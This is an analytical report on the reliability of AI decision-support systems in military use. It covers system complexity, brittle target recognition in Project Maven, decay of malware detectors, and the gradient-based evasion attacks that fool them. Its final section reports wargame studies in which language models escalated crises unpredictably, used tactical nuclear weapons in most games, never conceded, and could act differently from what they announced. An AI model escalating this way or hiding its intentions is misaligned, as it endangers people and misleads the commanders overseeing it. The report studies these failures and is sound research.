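Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, distinguish three ways in which AI makes a military decision more complex. Their article, in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, concerns the decision to go to war. They imagine a system in which one set of models monitors sensors for signs of escalation and another searches intelligence and media reports for anomalies. Both contribute to a threat analysis, which a leader reads and a third set of models uses to recommend a strategy.

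*Interactive and nonlinear complexity* comes from the connections between a system's parts. An error in one part can cause errors in others, and the symptom may appear far from its cause. In the imagined system, a mistaken threat analysis would reach the leader twice, once directly and once through the recommended strategy. The leader might then take the strategy as support for the analysis.

*Software complexity* comes from models that learn from data and whose reasoning is hard to follow. Assaad and Williams think this leads some users to trust a system too much and others to ignore it. They add that a system's unpredictability is limited because it can only do what its functions allow. This limit is reassuring for a program that only labels pictures, but less so when other programs act on the labels.

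*Dynamic complexity* comes from speed and scale. AI changes faster than the rules that govern it, and data reaches the system from many places with different delays. One recommendation may combine information from several moments, some of them unknown. If a launcher is driving at 40 kilometres an hour, a report two minutes old puts it within about 1.3 kilometres of its true position, while a report half an hour old may be 20 kilometres out. If the software ignores the reports' ages, it may show two launchers, or one at a point between the two reported positions where no launcher has been.

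Assaad and Williams base their argument on an imagined system and historical crises, without measurements, and say they know of no AI-DSS that leaders now use directly to decide on war. Their categories are useful mainly for deciding where to look for faults. Even a simple fusion program without AI would have the problem of mixing data of different ages.

### Normal accidents

The idea that connections can cause accidents is older than modern AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* bases the theory on two properties of systems. *Interactive complexity* means that failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that there is little slack, so one failure leads to the next before anyone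 can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take over a class. Perrow considers systems with both properties the most vulnerable.

At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training, which made things worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that prevented a complete meltdown.

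Perrow also discusses a military case, drawing on Scott Snook's study. Two American fighters shot down two friendly helicopters carrying peacekeepers over northern Iraq in 1994. (Perrow's article misstates this as Iran in 1991.) The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighter pilots challenged the helicopters by radio and flew past once to look. Snook attributes the result to many small mistakes, wrong expectations and poor coordination between units. The flight plan shows that the information needed to prevent the attack existed.

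An AI-DSS has most of the features that Perrow associates with complexity, including interconnected parts, indirect information and limited understanding. How tightly it is coupled depends on the task. Staff have days to check a suspicious figure in a forecast of next week's fuel needs, but only minutes to check a missile warning. Commanders can also tighten the coupling by letting the software send orders automatically or by shortening the time for review.

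In Perrow's theory, a "normal" accident is an unavoidable one, and he expects such accidents to be rare. He attributes most accidents to ordinary, preventable failures, and counts neither Chernobyl nor the loss of the Challenger space shuttle as a normal accident. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a particular failure rate from an AI-DSS.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues find further problems with Perrow's theory in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Perrow rates aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which he rates as less risky by design, has always been dangerous. They argue that these mismatches arise because he classified whole industries, although engineers choose how tightly to connect each system.

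They accept his main point about complexity, however, and give an example. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs, the movement produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The landing software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, the software and the engines had all worked as specified. A buyer who tests each part of an AI-DSS separately could miss a similar fault.

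### The objection from aircraft carriers

Some organisations are surprisingly good at avoiding failure, even if complex, hurried systems are bound to fail. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) spent time on US aircraft carriers, where young crews land jets on a moving deck among fuel and live weapons. The entire crew changes about every 40 months.

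Before a jet lands on a carrier, the crew must set each of the four engines that control the arresting cables for the aircraft's weight and speed. The carrier Enterprise made its 250,000th such landing in April 1987, after about a million settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting that lost an aircraft. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, and up to a dozen people listen in for mistakes. If three listeners each independently missed one mistake in a hundred, all three would miss only one in a million.

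Carriers have other protections. Units normally work below capacity so that they can take over from one that fails. Many officers can do several jobs, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flight operations if they see a danger. The crew practises constantly. When one carrier's preparation was cut by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment.

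This is strong evidence that people can run a dangerous and complicated operation safely for years, but weaker evidence that they could do so with an AI-DSS in war. Leveson and colleagues note that Rochlin's team observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain can delay flights in bad weather and aircraft can divert elsewhere. They also object to choosing organisations for their good safety records and then crediting those records to whatever practices one finds there. The book *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the researchers studied only parts of larger organisations, so good flight operations don't show that the whole ship worked equally well.

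The biggest difference is the pace of change. Carrier crews had decades to learn how their equipment behaved, and the Navy introduced major changes slowly. Maven's users had to switch language models within months. The carriers' habits of cross-checking, practice and keeping capacity in reserve should still help such users, but these users will have less time to learn in detail how their equipment behaves.

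### Brittleness and spare capacity

The carriers' reserve capacity is central to the work of David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) calls the opposite of brittleness *graceful extensibility*, the ability of a system to stretch beyond its limits when something surprising happens. A hospital emergency department does this when it changes its priorities and brings in extra resources after a mass accident. In slides published by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022), Woods distinguishes this ability from robustness, which covers only well-modelled disruptions.

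The quantity to watch, he argues, is *saturation*: how much of its capacity a system has already used up on current demands. Queueing theory shows why. Suppose a team can check 60 alerts an hour. In the simplest model, with random arrivals and checking times, clearing an alert takes an average of

1 / (60 − a) hours

where *a* is the number of alerts arriving per hour. At 48 alerts an hour, the average is 5 minutes. At 57 it is 20 minutes, and at 59 it is an hour. Above 60 the backlog keeps growing. A team that looks efficient because it is always busy can therefore fall far behind after a small increase in work.

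Woods calls this kind of breakdown *decompensation*, in which a group uses up its ability to respond while problems keep arriving. He describes two others. In one, groups work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goals in ways that harm the rest. In the other, a group sticks with an outdated approach and explains away the evidence against it, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

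Success can also use up capacity. Woods notes in slides from 2019 that people adapt to exploit an improvement, which creates new congestion and conflict elsewhere. The Army's use of Maven is probably an example. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven has made artillery so much faster at choosing targets that units will run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too.

Their best-known figure is that in 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a strong argument for the system, since the other 1,980 could do other work. But if the software stops, 20 people can't do the work of 2,000 by hand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that pressure to cut people and time could make armed forces less resilient when an AI-DSS fails. The danger may stay hidden, because skilled staff often fill gaps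 so quietly that managers, as Woods observes, don't realise how much the system depends on them.

In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods complains that people have dismissed brittleness since 1987 because they expected the next advance in AI to end it. His claim that every system has limits is hard to dispute, but too general to show how safe a particular system is. A model that fails on one picture in 10,000 has limits, but may be far safer than the staff it assists. His argument is most useful to a commander as a reason to ask how the organisation will cope when those limits matter.

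### When the links fail

In war, an enemy may attack communications, so armed forces plan for networks that are denied, degraded, intermittent or limited. The Royal Australian Air Force tells its members to expect AI to be critical under those conditions. Much of an AI-DSS's value comes from pooling data, so losing the network can remove that advantage just when the workload is greatest.

Suppose an artillery unit loses contact with headquarters at six in the morning. At seven, headquarters learns that families are sheltering in a building on the target list and moves it to the no-strike list. At eight, the unit's screen still shows the building as a valid target, even though its software is working as designed and its local data is consistent.

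Programming can't fully remove this problem. Under the CAP theorem, when the connection between sites is down, a database spread over those sites can't guarantee both that every working site answers requests and that all the answers agree. Designers must therefore choose whether the unit's software will withhold confirmation of the target until the link returns, or answer from its last copy and risk being wrong.

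The right choice depends on the task. A unit can safely count its own shells offline because it has the newest information about them. For the no-strike list, a sensible rule might require the unit to hold fire once its copy is more than an hour old. But holding fire could be fatal for an air-defence crew facing an incoming missile.

Leveson and colleagues argue that a sailor's authority to halt flight operations works because stopping is nearly always safe at sea. But at a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Local staff can make safe decisions without knowing what is happening elsewhere only if somebody has designed the system so that their choices don't endanger others.

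Perrow's dilemma about who should be in charge also applies here. Central control suits fast, tightly coupled operations because only the top has the complete picture, but when a failure is confusing, only the people nearby can work out what has happened, which favours local control. If a communications link breaks, the units cut off have to decide alone, and those that have never practised this will have to learn during the failure.

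Reconnection can cause new errors. A report from 6:30 may wait in a queue for two hours and arrive after one from 8:15. If the software keeps whichever report arrived last, it will replace the newer sighting with the older one. Two units that were out of contact may also have planned to hit the same launcher, each leaving a second launcher for the other.

### Gaps in what a force knows about itself

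Even with perfect links, an AI-DSS can lack simple facts about its own side. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that requires four long-range JASSM-ER missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two missiles. The plan looks complete even though the database doesn't record whether the pilots have the specific qualification this missile requires, so somebody has to ask the squadron.

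Treating the blank as a yes would be risky. If 90 percent of pilots held the qualification and pilots were chosen independently, both pilots would hold it in 81 percent of crews. On a day with 20 such missions, the chance that every crew was qualified would be about 1.5 percent. But many crews who could fly would be grounded if the software treated the blank as a no. It needs a third value, *unknown*, which prompts a call to the squadron while there is still time to change the plan.

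Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that the US military has become much better at sharing the locations of its own units, but has made relatively little progress on sharing information about ammunition stocks, available drivers, spare parts and pilots' qualifications. This information usually exists in a squadron's files or a transport company's spreadsheet. The people who keep these records worry that others will misread them or find mistakes. Those fears are reasonable, and the paper suggests involving these people in building the system instead of simply taking their data.

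Rochlin and colleagues saw an early version of the problem on the carrier Carl Vinson. A computer system called ZOG needed almost complete information about the ship's operations to work as its designers intended. Much of that information existed only in the crew's habits, and probably no single person in the Navy had all of it. The researchers judged it nearly impossible to gather without a special effort.

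A force that fills the gaps will gain a great deal. When a new target appears late in the planning cycle, moving one aircraft can upset refuelling, escorts and other missions. Staff rarely have time to work through all the consequences by hand, but delivery companies constantly use software to solve similar problems quickly. Replanning quickly also makes a force more resilient, because it depends less on the original plan.

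### What a resilient system needs

Leveson and colleagues would first remove hazards and unnecessary connections, which they consider cheaper and more effective than adding backups. The theory supports six requirements for the connections that remain.

1. Important conclusions need independent sources. Staff should be able to see which sensors, databases, links and suppliers each conclusion depends on. Testers can switch these off one at a time and count how many supposedly separate confirmations disappear.

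2. Every item needs a record of its age. This means the time of the observation as well as the time when the report arrived. Each type of information also needs its own expiry time, since the position of a bridge may stay correct for years and that of a launcher for minutes.

3. Uncertainty has to stay visible from the first step to the last. If the final step in the opening example displays only its own 95 percent, the commander sees a figure 18 points above the chain's real performance. When nobody can calculate the combined figure, the screen can at least show the weakest step and any missing facts.

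4. Units must be able to work locally when links fail. They need their own copy of the essential data, software that runs on their own computers, and rules agreed in advance about what they may do as the data ages. If the local computer runs a smaller model than headquarters does, that model needs its own tests.

5. People have to practise the manual fallback. A printed procedure doesn't show how many targets 20 people can handle with maps and radios. An exercise without the software would, and it would let a commander decide beforehand which work to drop.

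6. Somebody must have time to check. A headquarters can compare the number of alerts that arrive in an hour with the number its staff can examine properly, and keep a margin for bad days. This costs some of the promised savings, but perhaps not many. If the XVIII Airborne Corps kept 60 of the 1,980 people it no longer needed, it would have four times its present targeting staff and would still have cut the 2003 figure by 96 percent.

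## Tests of target recognition under changed conditions

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test that has become a standard example of a brittle military model. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then used another sensor to look for several missiles from nearly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but its confidence was still about 90 percent.

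The 65-point gap between confidence and accuracy is bad but not anomalous, because it falls within the range that Lehmann and colleagues measured under thick simulated cloud.

Simpson blamed the training data, which explains the program's 25 percent accuracy better than its 90 percent confidence. More overhead pictures, real or synthetic (generated from real ones), would probably have taught the program to recognise missiles from that angle, but not necessarily to lower its confidence for the next unfamiliar view. Simpson did not think the result was a reason to stop developing AI for target detection.

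The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together in this test, so the result doesn't show which change made the program perform worse. Testers would need eight trials to separate the effects (two sensors × two angles × one or several missiles), and Simpson described only two. He gave no score for the first trial and no number of pictures for either. Later accounts have made the test sound closer to combat than it was. In March 2026, Air Force Times wrote that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test in which the data came from a different sensor.

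### Maven's published scores

Maven's record is longer, but its published scores measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports one of the earliest, from December 2017, when the project sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to label video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. A few days into the trials, the algorithm correctly identified people, vehicles and types of building about 60 percent of the time. After a week and several software updates, the figure was about 80 percent.

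Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, gives a much less flattering account of this period in her 2026 book *Project Maven*. According to Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later found it somewhat useful, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), adds that the early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, the algorithms misidentified trees as people and rocks as buildings.

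The same program can have a success rate of 80 percent even if most of its detections are wrong, just as the hypothetical launcher detector found 90 percent of launchers while most of its alerts were false. Engineers call the share of real objects that a program finds its *recall*, and the share of its alerts that are correct its *precision*. News reports usually call both "accuracy".

The scores that journalists quote most often come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and fell below 30 percent in conditions like bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times attributes these numbers to Pentagon data. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter's digest of the Bloomberg report, adds that the analysts worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data was skewed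 towards deserts. The scores measure Maven's image recognition models, not the Maven Smart System as a whole.

Neither account gives the types of object, the number of pictures or the time the analysts had to look at each one. Any of these could change the result a great deal, since a tank on open sand is far easier to recognise than a gun under a net. The analysts' 84 percent is an overall score and is not directly comparable with Maven's 30 percent, because snow and fog hide things from people too and neither account gives the analysts' score in bad conditions. The accounts also don't give separate results for each sensor. Maven also uses radar, which works through cloud, so a low score for ordinary pictures on a cloudy day would not necessarily apply to everything on the screen.

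According to Manson's book *Point, click, destroy*, models' success rates dropped from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This was a relative loss of 57 percent, compared with an average loss of about 20 percent under new conditions in Doerksen and Kerner's satellite and aerial benchmark.

The difference could have several causes. A person fills only a few pixels of a drone's picture, so the background matters more than it does for a large object. The benchmark also averages mild changes with severe ones, and a move from desert to jungle is severe. Maven's models may also have been older and narrower than the foundation models in the benchmark. The review gives neither the date of the Philippine result nor the number of pictures behind it, so the 57 percent is a poor guide to performance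 in other jungles.

A foundation model would probably start with a higher score, even if changed conditions reduced it by a similar proportion. None of the published Maven scores measures how well the project's newer models perform after such a change.

The March 2026 article on the Air Force Times site gives a more recent estimate. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian maker of semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, when equipment is in the open. This is one manufacturer's impression, not a measurement, but a manufacturer would normally have reason to give a higher number.

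According to Manson's book, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its introduction in Ukraine. At that rate, a strip of front 50 kilometres long and 20 deep would contain about 10,000 incorrect detections. An analyst who spent five seconds on each would need about 14 hours to dismiss them all. That is a lot of extra work if the analyst already knows where to look, but it may take much less time than searching 1,000 square kilometres by eye.

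Software usually draws a box only when its confidence passes a set threshold, so the density of false alarms also depends on that threshold. If the staff raise it, they get fewer false boxes but miss more real vehicles. Readers can therefore learn little about a model's quality from its false-alarm figure unless they also know the share of vehicles it finds at the same threshold, which the review doesn't give.

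| Test or period | Published result | What the figure counts | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First combat trials of Maven | About 80% right after a week | Objects identified, probably recall | 9 years |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half wrong | Detections (precision) | 8 to 9 years |
| Air Force missile test | About 25% right | Unclear | At least 5 years |
| Maven, Afghanistan and then the Philippines | 70%, then 30% | "Success rate", not defined | Undated |
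| Maven, overall and in bad conditions | About 60%, and under 30% | Objects identified, probably recall | At least 2 years |
| Maven in Ukraine | 10 false detections per square km | False alarms by area | Undated, but after February 2022 |

People still cite the older numbers as if they were current. In 2026, for example, Air Force Times reported the 60 percent figure in the present tense. The older numbers are good evidence that changes of place and weather have hurt Maven's performance badly in the past, but weak evidence of how it performs now, after years of new data and much better models.

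### Retraining for Ukraine and the Pacific

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models had not been adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, Manson says in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). American staff gathered more satellite images and called companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which retrained the algorithms overnight. The long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv served as training material, and the models began to find things worth passing on to the Ukrainians.

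The best practical argument against treating brittleness as permanent is that retraining a model that fails in a new place may take only a few days and a supply of new images. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that the training set for a single algorithm is perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. If each takes 30 seconds to label, ten people could finish in little more than one eight-hour shift.

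But the column was an unusually easy subject, with many vehicles together in plain view. A model trained on it may have learned little about single tanks hidden in woods. Neither Manson's interview nor the reviews of her book include accuracy figures from before and after the retraining, so the size of the gain is unknown.

The models also had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. More pictures would help, but someone must first decide whether such a wreck should be labeled as a tank. An officer counting Russian losses needs the software to label it as one, while an officer looking for targets needs the software to leave it out. The same output would therefore get a different score depending on which officer was using it.

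In 2021 and 2022 the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Choosing among so many is sensible, but it can make the winners look better than they are. Imagine that all 1,500 had a true accuracy of 60 percent and that testers tried each on its own random set of 100 pictures. Luck alone would spread the scores, with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

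The best two dozen would then average about 72 percent, and would fall back to 60 percent on new pictures. Real algorithms differ in quality, so some of the chosen algorithms' lead would be genuine. Testers can measure how much by scoring them again on pictures that weren't used to choose them. The review doesn't describe how Maven's team chose its algorithms.

The shortage of data was worse for a possible war with China. The team tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines but found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission. After some resistance, the Navy agreed to hand over mission data. The team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from sources including ships, buoys, port cameras and infrared systems.

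The project also adapted models used to detect objects such as tanks in satellite images so that they could run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. Manson reports that they sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, and that the military showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. But she reports that automatic target recognition on these drones has not been successful overall. Recognition itself was part of the problem. There were also practical problems that a laboratory score for the model would not reveal: algorithms arrived late, they were difficult to fit to many kinds of drone, and some drone makers preferred their own software.

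Some US planners would accept a weaker model at sea. According to Manson, they argue that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so an algorithm would only need to detect ships, without identifying them. This is a much easier task, and a model that is brittle at identifying ships might be robust at detecting them. But the approach depends on the assumption that only enemies remain in the area. If a fishing boat has stayed behind, even a perfect ship detector will mark it as a target.

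### A model's score and a staff's score

Analysts and software also work together, and the pair can find many more objects than either would alone, or hardly any more. Suppose analysts find 84 percent of objects and Maven finds 60 percent, as in the 2024 figures. If their misses are independent, together they miss 6.4 percent (0.16 × 0.40) and find almost 94 percent. If Maven finds only easy objects that the analysts would have seen anyway, the pair finds 84 percent. Analysts who look only where Maven has drawn a box can find at most 60 percent.

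Two incidents in Manson's book suggest that the software can detect some things that people miss or are slow to notice. During a raid in the early days of the project, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had spotted. In the other incident, US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed that a shepherd had walked into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

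In the shepherd's case, 40 seconds could have decided whether he lived. But people retell incidents like these because they turned out well, and a program that mistakenly draws boxes around many rocks could also draw one around a shepherd by chance. Judging the result requires knowing how many false boxes appeared in the same video and whether an analyst would have paid attention to the right one. Later experiments examine how well people check such alerts.

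The strongest case for using Maven despite its lower score is that analysts can't look at everything. If they have time for a randomly chosen tenth of the imagery and find 84 percent of the objects in it, they find 8.4 percent of all the objects. Software that examines all the imagery finds 60 percent, or perhaps 30 percent in bad weather. To find more than the software does in ordinary conditions, analysts would have to examine more than 71 percent of the imagery (0.60 / 0.84). If the software's score fell to 30 percent, they would have to examine about 36 percent, or more if the weather hampered them too.

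This argument applies to searching large areas, but it gives much less support for relying on the software to identify a particular building before a strike. In that case, the analysts know exactly where to look, so the relevant comparison is again between 84 percent and 60 percent.

### Public pictures and secret ones

Civilian researchers test their models mostly on public images, which may be harder or easier to recognise than the images a military model is used on. Armed forces have pictures that no university can get. One defence official told Manson that the United States watches the Chinese military "all the time" to collect training data. A model trained on such an archive could recognise Chinese ships far better than any public benchmark would suggest. On the other hand, ordinary public collections don't show enemies trying to hide from the model, so scores on them may overstate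 how well it would work in war. Secret archives can also have large gaps, as the P-8s' empty hard drives show.

The people who hold the secret scores have published few of them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has been responsible for Maven's image recognition since January 2023, and its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with "high accuracy". In May 2025 the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes during an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. Much of that improvement may be real, but a faster process can also deliver wrong labels sooner.

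NGA now checks its models more formally. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* describes an accreditation scheme with set criteria for accuracy, reliability and security, and a standard "model card" for recording the results. By then the agency had accredited two models, one of them Maven's. This is a small start for a programme that once had 1,500 algorithms to choose from, although it uses far fewer.

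There is good reason to keep the details secret, because an enemy could use a list of Maven's scores by weather and terrain to decide when and where to move. But the officers who use the system and the legislators who fund it need that list to know when and where it performs poorly. A single overall score would not help them much. An officer in the Philippines, for example, needs the score for jungle and the date of the images used to measure it.

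### Malware and network intrusions

Recognition models are also used to find malicious programs and intruders on computer networks. Researchers can measure the effect of time more easily in this field because files and connections usually carry dates. Analysts also often learn eventually which of them were harmful, whereas an army may never learn whether the shape under a net was a launcher.

In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a report for the US Air Force published by the research institute RAND, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) found distribution shift in standard datasets on intrusions and malware, though it was easier to detect in some datasets than in others. They recommend that anyone who runs an AI-based security system divide its data into segments and measure how performance changes between them. For example, a team could train a detector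 on files from January to June and then test it separately on files from each later month.

The results give what Steier and colleagues call a data decay rate, from which the team can estimate the system's shelf life, the time before it needs complete retraining. In the simplest case performance falls in a straight line:

shelf life = (starting accuracy − lowest acceptable accuracy) / loss per month

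A detector that starts at 97 percent, loses one point a month and must stay above 92 percent has a shelf life of five months. Real decay may be less regular, because attackers can change their methods suddenly. The shelf life is therefore better used as a deadline for retraining than as a guarantee that the system will work until then.

Decay also limits how much training data is useful. If a team labels 20,000 files a month and each file stays useful for only six months, the team can never have more than 120,000 useful files. Steier and colleagues conclude that the need for recent data limits how high performance can go.

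They also recommend statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares old and new data directly. For some measurable feature, such as file size, let F(x) be the share of old files no larger than x and G(x) the same share for new files. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

If half of last year's files were under two megabytes and only 30 percent of this year's are, D is at least 0.2. The check doesn't need labels for the new files, so it can run every day and detect a change before anyone knows whether accuracy has dropped.

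With a million files in each group, a gap of about 0.002 is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the test can trigger a warning over a change that does no harm. Like any measure that ignores labels, it can also miss a serious problem, such as malicious code hidden in files that look just like last year's harmless ones.

*TESSERACT* (2024) examined malware detectors on 259,230 Android apps collected over five years, with smaller case studies of Windows programs and PDF files. It found biases in how earlier studies had tested such detectors. Picking test files at random from all the years can give a misleadingly high score, because the detector then learns from apps that appeared after the ones it has to judge, which no detector in use could do. A tester of launcher detectors would make the same mistake by taking training and test pictures from the same week of drone video.

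The study also found that periodic tuning can significantly improve performance and that combining several strategies can delay the decay. This supports the case for adoption, since much of the loss comes from going too long without updating a model. An armed force that budgets for regular updates can expect a better detector than the ageing ones in the study.

Updates may not be enough against an attacker who also tampers with the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested Android malware detectors on apps from increasingly long after their training period, with and without deliberate attacks. One of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method, changes the list of numbers *x* that describes an app into

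x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, ∇ℓ shows how that penalty changes with each number in *x*, and ε is a small step. The attack shifts every number in *x* slightly in the direction that makes a mistake more likely. The researchers calculated the attacks on a substitute model, without access to the detector under test, as a real attacker might have to.

As the time since training grew, the detectors became less accurate on ordinary apps and on tampered ones. In some set-ups the attacks also succeeded more often, particularly when they used the fast gradient sign method or targeted detectors that examine an app's code without running it. Retraining on all the data collected so far reduced the loss of robustness but did not remove it.

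The attacks changed only the numbers that describe an app. Real attacks could be harder, because a programmer might not be able to build a working app that matches the changed numbers. But the result is still a reason to test for ageing and tampering together, since a detector certified in January as resistant to attack may be easier to fool by June, which would make the certificate out of date.

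## Simulations and benchmarks of language models in military planning

In an AI-DSS, a language model summarises intelligence reports, answers questions about documents and helps to draft plans. The most ambitious task is proposing a *course of action*, a plan offered to a commander as an option. According to *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025), the US government asked in 2024 for proposals to automate this work. US forces were using Claude inside Maven by the time of the 2026 war with Iran, and the Air Force has tried planning software alongside human teams. But most published evidence on language models in planning comes from simulated crises and written exercises.

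### Errors without a wrong label

A launcher detector chooses from a fixed list of labels, so testers can count how often it picks the right one. A language model's mistakes are harder to see because many different texts could be good answers to the same request. If a model summarizes a report that a brigade "may have moved" by writing that it "has moved", the summary reads just as smoothly as a correct one.

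The answer can also depend on how an officer words the request, and the same request can produce different answers. Before choosing each word, the model gives every candidate word *i* a raw score *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

This is the formula that classifiers use for their confidence scores, with the addition of *T*, the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose the next word in a plan could be "blockade", with a score of 2, or "patrol", with a score of 1. The model writes "blockade" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and practically always at 0.01. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but the repeated answer may be wrong, and rewording the request can change the scores.

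Finally, a claim of robustness needs a stated task and range of conditions, and a general assistant has neither. Officers might ask it about subjects as different as fuel and the law of blockade, so testers can only sample the possible questions.

### The first escalation studies

Early research mostly asked whether language models would make a crisis worse. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base play a wargame in which one model at a time ran eight imaginary countries for 14 days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), each country chose from 27 actions, with escalation scores ranging from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only model not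 trained on human ratings of its answers.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues presented language models and national security experts with a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. Newer models are much more capable than any in either study, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

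Elbaum and Panter showed how easily a user could change such results. They reran part of Rivera's game on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, ten times for each setting. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. An instruction to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times across the ten runs at the original settings. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

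Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. This is a reasonable response to the earlier alarm, since a staff can add an instruction in a minute at no cost. But the instruction more than halved escalation by adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, so a careless addition might raise escalation without the user noticing. The game also didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a lower escalation score does not necessarily mean better advice.

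CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, built with the company Scale AI, covers more situations. According to Elbaum and Panter, it tested which set responses seven models chose in 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when prompted to act for the United States or Britain. The temperature was 0 throughout, so randomness can't explain the differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now obsolete, but the differences show why a system needs new tests when its model changes.

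### Nuclear crises and deadlines

Payne's simulations, published in February 2026, used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

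In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest option the models chose, returning to the starting position, made up about 7 percent of actions.

The most useful result for testers is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario set a deadline. Against other models, it was restrained and lost all four games without a deadline, but won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a gap in win rates at least this large would still arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

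The rules of the game probably explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and enough territory won the game. For a model that inferred this rule from earlier turns, the game gave an incentive to escalate and none to concede. However, the rule applied with and without deadlines, so it can't by itself explain why GPT-5.2's behavior changed.

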